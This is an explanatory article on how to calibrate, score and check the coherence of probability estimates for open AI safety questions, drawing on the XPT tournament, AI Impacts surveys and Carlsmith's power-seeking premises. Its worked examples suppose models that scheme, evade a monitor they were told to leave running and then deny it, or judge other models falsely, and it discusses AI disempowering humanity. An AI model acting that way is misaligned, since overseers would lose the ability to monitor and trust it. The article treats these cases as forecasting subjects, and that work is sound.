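# Calibration of probability estimates on unresolved technical questions in AI safety

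## What calibration means, and why open questions escape the usual test

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to many events and about 70% of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only half of them happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Weather forecasters can check themselves this way every day because they know by the next day whether it rained.

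Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also state probabilities. They estimate how likely it is that a training method will produce a model that deceives its developers, that AI systems will do most AI research by a given year, or that AI will drive humanity extinct. Many of these questions will stay open for decades, and some will never get an answer. Forecasters say a question "resolves" when it gets an agreed answer that they can score forecasts against. Until then, they can't check a probability in the usual way.

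### Belief, calibration and discrimination

A probability in this setting is a degree of belief. A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) sets out a standard way of tying such a belief to behaviour. A person's probability for an event is the number at which they would consider a small bet on it fair. Someone whose probability is 0.3 would accept a bet that pays $7 if the event happens and costs $3 if it does not, and would just as readily take the other side. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities for the same event without either reasoning badly.

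A calibration test groups the days on which a forecaster gave rain about the same probability, such as 30%, and plots that probability against the proportion of those days on which it rained. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal, where the two are equal. Experienced weather forecasters do well on this test, according to work from 1977 that Dawid cites. He adds that passing it is not enough to make a forecaster good, since someone who announced the long-run frequency of rain every morning would also pass.

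Suppose a developer has 100 models, and a thorough audit will eventually establish that 10 of them deceive their users. Ana knows only this overall frequency, the base rate, so she gives each model a 10% chance of being deceptive. Ben has read test transcripts, and he gives a 40% chance to 20 of the models, 8 of which prove deceptive, and a 2.5% chance to the other 80, 2 of which prove deceptive. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's estimates help the developer decide which models to hold back.

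Ana lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, calls a forecaster in her position the useless forecaster, because listeners hear only the probability they already had. At the other extreme he puts the perfect forecaster, who says only 0 or 1 and is always right, but both count as well calibrated.

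### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a single number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it does not, and closer to zero is better.

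Both rules are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% worsens the expected score to 0.25. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the use of proper rules as a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology to the 1970s.

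The Brier score can also be split into parts. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) reviews the meteorologist Allan Murphy's version, in which the average score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is what a forecaster would score by always stating the base rate. For the 100 models it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and it is the same for every forecaster. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency among the forecasts given that probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. A third forecaster, Chloe, picks out the same 20 suspicious models as Ben but gives them 80% instead of 40%.

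| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Ben | 40% for 20, 2.5% for 80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| Chloe | 80% for 20, 2.5% for 80 | 0.0320 | 0.0225 | 0.0995 |

Chloe knows everything that Ben knows about which models to worry about, and she still scores worse than Ana, who knows nothing about any particular model. Overconfidence has cost her more than her knowledge was worth. (Some authors, Merkle and Hartman among them, add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier figure for a two-way question.)

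Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination works best when all the forecasts concern one kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman point out that in a mixed set of questions, the base rate depends on an arbitrary choice of which answer to list first, and the calibration and discrimination figures change with it. AI safety questions usually come in mixed sets, so a team that reports these figures should say how it grouped and coded the questions.

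The Brier score and the log score treat very small probabilities differently. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster had put at 1% and another at 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. For this reason Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend log scoring for questions about human extinction. They note that a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives a log score of minus infinity, which no later score can offset, whereas the Brier penalty is bounded.

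### How many answers a test needs

Even when questions have known answers, testing calibration takes many of them. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, the expected number that happen is 16, with a standard deviation (the typical departure due to luck) of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8. A result of 14 is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get 14 or fewer about one time in five. An overconfident forecaster, whose "80%" events really happen 70% of the time, will get 16 or more about one time in four and appear calibrated. To have at most a 5% chance of failing the calibrated forecaster and a 20% chance of passing the overconfident one, a tester needs roughly 110 resolved forecasts, all at the 80% level.

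This arithmetic assumes that the outcomes are independent, and in AI they often will not be. One unexpected jump in what models can do might settle a dozen forecasts in the same direction. If the 20 questions form four groups of five, and all the questions in a group resolve the same way, the standard deviation rises from 1.8 to 4, and even 12 hits would be unremarkable.

Testing small probabilities takes even more resolved questions. If a forecaster correctly gives 3% to each of 100 independent events, there is still about a 5% chance that none of them will happen. So it takes roughly 100 resolved questions before seeing no events becomes meaningful evidence that 3% was too high. Evidence about how well anyone forecasts at probabilities this low is scarce.

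The word "calibrated" hardly applies to a single forecast of a single event. If an event given a probability of 80% happens, that neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay on how forecasters can judge their own scores, points out that the "true probability" of an event is unknown, so there is no direct way to tell how hard a question was. A test can instead assess the person or method that produced the forecast, using other forecasts from the same source. To call an estimate of extinction risk "well calibrated" is to claim that its source does well on other questions and that the skill carries over to this one. People usually disagree about whether the skill carries over.

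The essay suggests comparing the score a forecaster received with the score the forecaster should have expected. This is a sensible check once the answers are known. An open question has only the expected score, which depends solely on the stated probability (0.21 for a forecast of 70%, whoever makes it), so it gives no information about the forecaster.

A forecaster's confidence in their own calibration cannot fill the gap either. Dawid proved that forecasters who make predictions in sequence, learn each outcome, and always obey the rules of probability must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. They would have to dismiss any amount of evidence to the contrary. Dawid considered this an embarrassment for the theory, since no realistic forecaster is so sure. In practice, a set of probabilities can obey every rule of probability and still be badly out of line with the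 world, and checking the probabilities only against each other will not reveal the error.

### Why a question may have no answer

Questions in AI safety lack answers for different reasons, and the reason affects what a team can do about it.

Some open questions are merely slow to resolve. If the wording is clear, somebody will be able to say in 2045 whether AI systems carry out AI research without human direction by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, while the relevance of those that resolve quickly is debatable. An answer that takes decades arrives long after the decision it should have informed.

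Other questions depend on a condition that may never hold. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. A team might forecast whether the text will stay informative (the field's term is "monitorable") if developers begin to reward or punish models for what they write in it. If no developer ever does so, no one can score the forecast.

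A counterfactual question is about something that did not happen, such as whether a model released last year would have deceived its users if its developer had left out one stage of safety training. The developer could train a second model without that stage, which would provide useful evidence, but the question is about the original model. Policy questions often take the same form. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking forecasters what a policy would achieve if it took effect immediately, so that they don't also have to guess whether politicians will adopt it. They accept that such claims can never resolve objectively.

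Other questions are open because their meaning is in dispute. Researchers call a model "scheming" if it hides aims of its own behind cooperative behaviour until it can act on them. Two researchers might read the same transcripts, and one might see a concealed plan where the other sees an imitation of stories about concealed plans. Waiting does not help much, and more data may not either, unless the researchers first agree on what would count as scheming.

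Finally, some outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If AI causes human extinction, forecasters who gave it a high probability cannot be rewarded for being right. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether this tempts forecasters to lower their estimates, since only the optimists could ever be seen to have been right. It also asks whether experts' estimates are influenced by a wish to protect their prestige and reputation.

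### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of these obstacles arose in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-run questions who had earned the label in an earlier research project or performed at the top of later tournaments. The other 80 were experts recruited from existential-risk groups, university departments and research labs. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, warns that this recruitment probably drew in people more worried than is typical of their fields.

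Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, which debated the forecasts and summarised the strongest arguments for high and low estimates. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Because outcomes in 2100 would not be known in time to pay anyone, they rewarded long-run forecasts by how well each person predicted what the other participants would say.

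The institute's post on AI risk, written with Rose Hadshar, gives the median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it reduces the human population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
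| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the domain experts put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For extinction by 2030, the experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters'. The expert figures come from only 29 or 30 people, compared with 88 superforecasters. Estimates from outside the tournament vary much more widely. Those that Hadshar lists range from 0.0005% to 10%, though their end dates differ and some cover a wider range of disasters than extinction.

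Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, and despite incentives to persuade, neither side had materially moved the other. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of being proved wrong is further in the future. If so, the absence of outcomes both hides errors and makes them more likely. The disagreement may also extend beyond AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

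The tournament's questions can lack an answer for several reasons. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. If no such system exists by 2070, those conditional estimates will never be scored. Another question asked about pathogens escaping from laboratories. Because the cause of an outbreak can be disputed, the organisers planned to ask a panel of experts about each one. Williams explains that if the panel thinks a leak is 30% likely, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event. Forecasts can then be scored, but the score partly measures agreement with the panel.

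Even if we waited until 2100, we could not tell which group's extinction forecast was nearer the truth. The superforecasters' median forecast gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then, and the experts' gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, with log scores of −0.004 for them and −0.030 for the experts. Extinction would favour the experts by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

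Credentials also don't establish whose estimates to trust. The superforecasters earned their record mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. The experts know the subject, but many chose it because they were already worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

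It is also possible that both groups are well calibrated. DeGroot gives an example of two experts who only ever say 25% or 75% and sometimes contradict each other, yet are both well calibrated in his sense, which means that a listener who heard only one of them would adopt that expert's number unchanged. Each expert has different evidence, and a listener who hears both can predict the event perfectly. It is hard to say whether the superforecasters and the AI experts also had different evidence, but after four months of sharing their arguments they ought to have had much of it in common.

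Some checks do not require the final outcome. On the day a team states a probability, it can rewrite the question until two people would agree on what counts as a yes, check whether related probabilities are consistent with the rules of probability, and test the same forecasters on questions whose answers the tester already knows. Within days, it can score forecasters on how well they predict one another's estimates. Over weeks and months, it can check whether an estimate changes as a rational estimate should. The team can also choose questions that bear on the distant one but resolve in a year or a few years. The ordinary test is the slowest, and a team can apply it to old forecasts as they come due.

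## Stating the question so that it could be settled

A team first checks the question's wording and, so that the question can be settled, replaces each vague term with something observable. Forecasters call this operationalisation. Its drawback is that the observable substitute is rarely quite what the team was worried about.

Even carefully written questions sometimes turn out to have no valid answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system of AI agents that writes forecasting questions from news articles and company reports. One agent drafts a "proto-question", which is clear in general but can't be settled objectively. Another adds precise criteria, and further agents reject questions that are trivial, ambiguous or hard to look up. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after this filtering and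 the removal of duplicates. A few months later, a human expert tried to settle 100 of these and found that 3 had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources that the other two relied on did not publish the figure. The researchers estimate a failure rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. All of these questions were due within about three months, whereas a question about AI models that nobody has built yet stays open much longer, which leaves more time for something to make it unanswerable.

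### From a loose question to a sharp one

Suppose a developer plans to reward a model for completing long tasks on a computer, and a safety team asks, "Will this training method produce a scheming model?"

The team must first choose the AI system. A question about "this training method" could cover one model or every model anyone ever trains this way. The team picks the first model the developer releases after using the method. That leaves out the larger models that will follow, which may worry the team most.

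Nobody can directly observe the hidden aims that make a model a schemer, so the team next chooses a behaviour that would be evidence of them. The question resolves as yes if the model evades a monitoring program that it was told to leave running and then denies having done so. The answer no longer depends on motive, so a model that was only imitating stories about rogue AI would count as a yes, and a schemer that was waiting to act would count as a no.

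The question also needs to specify the test, or the answer will depend on how many trials somebody runs. The team asks an outside group to write 1,000 scenarios and keep them secret from the developer, and it sets the threshold at 10 scenarios. This test is likely to miss rare behaviour. A model that misbehaved once in every 100,000 trials would have only about a 1% chance of misbehaving at least once in 1,000.

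The team requires a release by the end of 2028 and a test within six months of it. Later discoveries by users will not affect the answer, however important.

Someone also has to read the transcripts and decide whether an evasive reply counts as a denial. The team names three judges from outside the developer, appoints deputies in case any of them drops out, and doesn't show them the forecasts until they have voted. The team gets a definite answer this way but accepts that it may reflect blind spots the judges share.

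Finally, the developer may never use the method. The team could then cancel the question or count it as a no, and the correct forecast depends on which rule it chooses. If there is a 30% chance that the developer uses the method, and a 20% chance that the resulting model fails the test if it does, a forecaster should answer 20% if the team would cancel and 6% if it would count a no. The team wants to know about the method, so it chooses to cancel and accepts a 70% chance that nobody will score the forecast.

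The whole question now reads:

> This question applies if the developer releases a model trained with this method by 31 December 2028 and the model is tested on 1,000 secret scenarios within six months of release. Will at least two of the three named judges find that, in 10 or more of those scenarios, the model evaded a monitor it had been told to leave running and then denied doing so? If there is no such release, or nobody runs the test, the question is void.

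Even this version has a weakness because, as Karger and colleagues warn, a condition may be more likely to hold in better or worse states of the world. If the developer would use the method only after finding strong evidence that it was safe, forecasters should give a low probability, which would be little help in predicting what happens when a careless company copies the method. The question could instead ask what would happen if the developer applied the method to its current model tomorrow. That would avoid the problem but make the question counterfactual.

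Questions about what is possible have a similar problem. In 2000, someone might have predicted that by 2020 a program could learn to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. The techniques of 2020 could very probably have done it. But if nobody had tried, a strict judge would still have marked the prediction wrong.

A good way to find remaining gaps is to invent a few awkward outcomes and ask two colleagues to settle the question for each. People often miss the gaps in their own predictions. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts its writer's January prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, after a run of news about AI systems proving theorems, the writer decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous.

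### Getting back to the question that matters

A model that schemes well would pass the team's test. To estimate how likely scheming is, the team therefore has to combine its forecast on the sharp question with two further estimates. Suppose it gives a 15% chance that the model fails the test, a 60% chance that a model that fails is a schemer, and a 10% chance that a model that passes is one. The probability of scheming is then 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 17.5%. Almost half of that comes from cases in which the model passes the test.

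The team can score only the 15% against the judges' verdict. The 60% and the 10% are as hard to check as the original question, but the team should still write them down, because otherwise readers will treat the 15% as the probability of scheming. Karger and colleagues also recommend asking both kinds of question side by side.

### Letting a judge decide

When a term is too contested for any list of criteria, the question can be about what a named person will conclude. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), for example, asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*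 notes that the 9% is the median of only five people's forecasts. The 12 to 15 experts from all fields who answered gave 3%.

The advantage of a judge over fixed criteria is that a person can take account of things nobody foresaw when the question was written. The tournament's separate question on "advanced AI" required a single system to pass four tests, one of which was to learn the classic Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A system could transform the economy without passing that test, and a system that passed it could change very little.

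Critics object that forecasters end up predicting the judge's verdict instead of the event itself. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI by 2030, but only a one-in-five chance that Bostrom would recognise it in time if it arrived, should answer 1%. So should someone who puts the chance of AGI at 1% and expects Bostrom to recognise it immediately. A reader who sees only the 1% can't tell these two views apart, although their estimates of the chance of AGI differ by a factor of five. Bostrom might also change his standard as AI improves, or decline to give a verdict.

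This seems to matter in practice. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 when the organisers asked directly in a survey after the tournament. Hadshar notes that the survey did not reward accuracy. It also drew answers from more people and defined AGI strictly, as roughly the full replacement of human labour. Even so, the 20.5% is hard to read as the superforecasters' probability of AGI in that sense.

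A panel's answer depends less on one person's quirks, and a panel that meets years later can use evidence that has emerged since. Its time is expensive, but it need not answer every question. In one experiment, forecasters predicted what a researcher would conclude about claims after spending 45 minutes on each. She examined only a random selection, and the forecasters did not know which claims she would pick, so they had a reason to take care over all of them. In the same way, a panel with time for 10 questions could support forecasts on 100.

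Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting tools, has explored a more ambitious version, in which people leave most hard questions until shortly after someone builds AGI, when they should be easier to answer. For example, the parties could agree today that the most trusted AI system available in ten years will grade a particular safety strategy, and forecasters could start predicting the grade now. That system would have more evidence than anyone has today and might cost far less than a human panel.

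An AI that judges a question about scheming could belong to the same line of models as the one it is judging. If later AI systems have hidden aims, their verdict on an earlier model is worthless, and forecasters who expect this will score best by predicting the false verdict. So far, the evidence on AI judges comes from much easier questions. Bosse and colleagues found that their AI agents settled news questions correctly about 95% of the time. But the three Gemini 3 Pro agents that did most of the work would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions, partly because they accepted snippets from search results without checking the source. These agents were poor at recognising when the evidence doesn't settle a question, which judges of AI safety questions will often need to do.

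### How wording moves the answers

Two clear questions that mean nearly the same thing can still get very different answers. The best evidence comes from the research group AI Impacts, which in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences.

AI Impacts asked some survey respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", defined as when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should be possible at least as early as high-level machine intelligence, but respondents forecast it much later. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 participants, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour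 by 2116. In the 2016 survey, the 50% forecasts were for 45 and 122 years later, respectively.

The form of the answer also affects the estimate. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. In 2016, the first group's median answer was that high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the second group gave a median probability of 30% for the same period.

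AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The gaps also imply a minimum error. If two groups give 50% and 30% for the same event by the same date, at least one group is off by 10 percentage points or more. Similarly, if the two milestones are equivalent, either 2047 or 2116 is off by at least 34 years. Surveying more people would not help, because everyone who sees a given version is subject to the same effect. A team that used only one version would find a small sampling error and see no sign of the problem.

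Forecasting experience does not seem to remove the effect. Hadshar reports that about 26% of the superforecasters in the post-tournament survey gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the shares were 36% and 61%, and the two extra years can't plausibly explain these gaps.

The choice of definition can matter even more. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" that passes four tests was 2060. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Someone could quote either figure as the superforecasters' view of when powerful AI will arrive. The definitions describe different events, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But a reader who is told only "powerful AI" can't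 tell which event the number refers to.

An easy precaution is to ask half of the forecasters the question in one form and half in another, and to publish the difference between the two groups' answers alongside the estimate. Someone working alone can answer one version now and the other a week later.

### Breaking the question into steps

Another way to sharpen a broad question is to divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that have advanced skills, make and carry out plans, and understand their situation well enough to gain and keep power. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's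 future potential, whether or not everyone dies.

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, later asked a group of them to assign probabilities to the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) lists their final medians beside his own figures.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
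|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
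| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The table shows where the two sides disagree, which the overall figures of 5% and 1% do not. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems will be feasible, tempting to build and hard to make safe. Those three premises multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They were far more optimistic about what happens next, with the remaining premises multiplying to 0.5% for them and about 25% for him. The largest gap is over whether humanity could recover after AI systems had done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, so further argument would be most useful there.

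The way a question is split into steps can push the answer in either direction. Critics of long chains worry mainly about what they call the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give extreme probabilities, and in a long chain the hesitation compounds. If a forecaster ought to give 95% to each of six steps and cautiously gives 85%, the product falls from 74% to 38%. Forecasters may also keep reasoning about today's world when, by the fifth premise, they are supposed to picture one in which existing safeguards have already failed badly. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose own estimate was over 77%, reviewed the report and argued that the chain should instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. With six such requirements at 80% each, the chance of survival is only 26%.

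Defenders of the method can reply that multiplying is sound as long as each estimate assumes the earlier steps. Any error would then come from the forecasters, and a team can check for it by also asking them for the overall probability. Good Judgment's survey made this comparison. The final overall estimate was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplication, which is the direction critics predict. But a product of medians is hard to interpret, because a different person may be in the middle on each premise. In the first round, when the superforecasters worked alone, the pattern was reversed: the medians multiplied to about 0.9%, and the median overall estimate was 0.3%. The survey therefore doesn't show that the chain consistently pushed estimates down, though it doesn't rule this out for individual forecasters.

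The product of a chain of probabilities can also be too low because the chain describes only one route to the outcome. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, estimated a 30% probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI and a 35–40% probability of existential catastrophe from AI by any route. A team should therefore present the product as the probability of one route and estimate the others separately.

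A shared set of premises also does not make people's estimates converge. The report's reviewers gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to Soares's figure of over 77%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, according to the online summary *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*. He writes that the superforecasters' lower estimates made him somewhat more sceptical of his view but did not change it much, partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

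There is some evidence that breaking a question into subquestions improves accuracy, although it comes from short-run questions. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI forecaster do this, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of the gain may have come from the additional research that the subquestions involved.

Breaking up a question also helps to isolate the part that nobody can settle. A panel could decide whether AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage, but Carlsmith regards the last premise, about how bad it would be for humans to lose control for good, as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. Without that premise, the question is only about permanent disempowerment, and Carlsmith's figures multiply to 5.4% and the superforecasters' to 0.5%. Forecasters can then argue about the probability of losing control without first agreeing on how bad it would be.

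## Checking whether the probabilities fit together

Once a team has settled the wording of its questions, it can check whether its answers are consistent. Suppose the team gives a 25% chance that a model is scheming and a 70% chance that it is not. Exactly one of these must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 95%, so at least one of them is wrong. The team can run this check on the day it makes the estimates, because it doesn't need to know whether the model is scheming. Forecasters call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys all the rules of probability.

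### Four rules and one set of estimates

In this example, Dana, a researcher on the team, answers six questions about a model before its release. A "catastrophe" here means the model causes at least 1,000 deaths.

| Question | Dana's answer |
|---|---|
| Is the model scheming? | 25% |
| Is the model free of scheming? | 70% |
| Will it cause a catastrophe? | 12% |
| Will it cause a catastrophe, if it is scheming? | 30% |
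| Will it cause a catastrophe, if it is not scheming? | 4% |
| Is it scheming, and will it also cause a catastrophe? | 15% |

Her first two answers break the negation rule, since they add up to 95%.

Under the consequence rule, if one event can't happen without another, it can't be the more likely of the two. Dana breaks this rule by giving 15% to a catastrophe caused by a scheming model but only 12% to a catastrophe of any kind.

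Under the conditional product rule, the probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Dana's answers imply 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5%, which is half of the 15% she gave. (Comparing the product of Carlsmith's premises with a direct overall estimate applies the same rule to a longer chain.)

Under the rule of total probability, the overall chance of a catastrophe is the average of the chances with and without scheming, weighted by how likely each case is. That gives 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 10.5%, but Dana said 12%.

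These rules show that the numbers are inconsistent, but not which one to change. To repair the conditional product, Dana could lower the 15% to 7.5%, raise the 30% to 60%, or raise the 25% to 50%. Lowering the 15% seems the obvious choice because it would also satisfy the consequence rule, but she should look at her reasons before she changes anything. Perhaps she pictured a single rogue model when she gave the 30%, and many copies working together when she gave the 15%. If so, checking the numbers has led her to a question about the risk itself that she had not noticed, which is whether the models would act alone or together.

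### What incoherence costs

The traditional argument for coherence is about betting. If Dana would take either side of a small bet at her stated probabilities, someone who knows nothing about AI can take her money:

- The bettor sells Dana a ticket for $15 that pays her $100 if the model is scheming and causes a catastrophe.
- The bettor buys a ticket from her for $7.50 that pays $30 if the model is scheming.
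- They agree that, if the model is scheming, the bettor will stake that $30 on a catastrophe at Dana's 30%, to win $100.

If the model is not scheming, the bettor keeps $15 − $7.50 = $7.50. If it is scheming but causes no catastrophe, the bettor also wins $30 and loses $30, which leaves the same $7.50. If it causes a catastrophe, the $100 the bettor wins covers the $100 owed to Dana, which again leaves $7.50.

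A guaranteed loss shows that the numbers are incoherent, but it is a poor measure of how incoherent they are. If Dana never changed her prices, the bettor could repeat the same bets and make an unlimited profit from even a tiny inconsistency. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) solves this by assuming that prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves a probability from an old value to a new one earns the new value's log score minus the old one's once the answer is known. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that the bettor can guarantee.

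For the negation rule, the measure has a simple formula. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and n to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n) )

The measure is zero when p and n add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, and answers of 50% and 51% score about 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure at 0.01 or above, since human and machine forecasters are never perfectly consistent and small inconsistencies should not count as failures. The measure penalises the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 89% and 1% score 0.057, although their sum misses 100% by ten points, the same as for 50% and 60%.

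Dana's three answers break the conditional product rule with a score of 0.0145, so she fails that check. The bettor secures this profit by moving Dana's probabilities to a coherent set, as follows.

| What happens | Scheming: 25% to 27.6% | Catastrophe if scheming: 30% to 38.7% | Both: 15% to 10.7% | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming and a catastrophe | +0.098 | +0.256 | −0.339 | 0.015 |
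| Scheming, no catastrophe | +0.098 | −0.133 | +0.050 | 0.015 |
| No scheming | −0.035 | void | +0.050 | 0.015 |

Because the profit is a difference in log scores, the table also shows that the new probabilities will have a higher total score than Dana's, however the questions resolve. A team can rarely know that one set of estimates is better than another before any question resolves. However, the guarantee applies only to the total, so if 25% was the right probability for scheming, the adjustment has made that estimate worse.

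A threshold of 0.01 is too lenient for questions about extinction. If a forecaster gives extinction a 0.1% chance and survival a 99% chance, the second estimate implies a 1% extinction risk, ten times the first, yet the pair scores only 0.005 and passes. For very small probabilities, a team should also check the ratio of the stated number to the implied one.

### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

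Paleka and colleagues tested whether coherence predicts accuracy in language models. They used eight models from 2024, some both with and without instructions to reason before answering. The questions had known answers, but the events took place after the models' training data ended. The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. They turned these into groups of related questions for ten checks. Besides the four rules above, the checks covered paraphrases, three-step chains and combinations of "and" and "or". They put each question to the model separately, without showing it its other answers.

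The models were often incoherent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites. The researchers also compared each model's average violation with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent models tend to be more accurate.

| Check (arbitrage measure) | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
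|---|---|---|
| Conditional product | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-step conditional product | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

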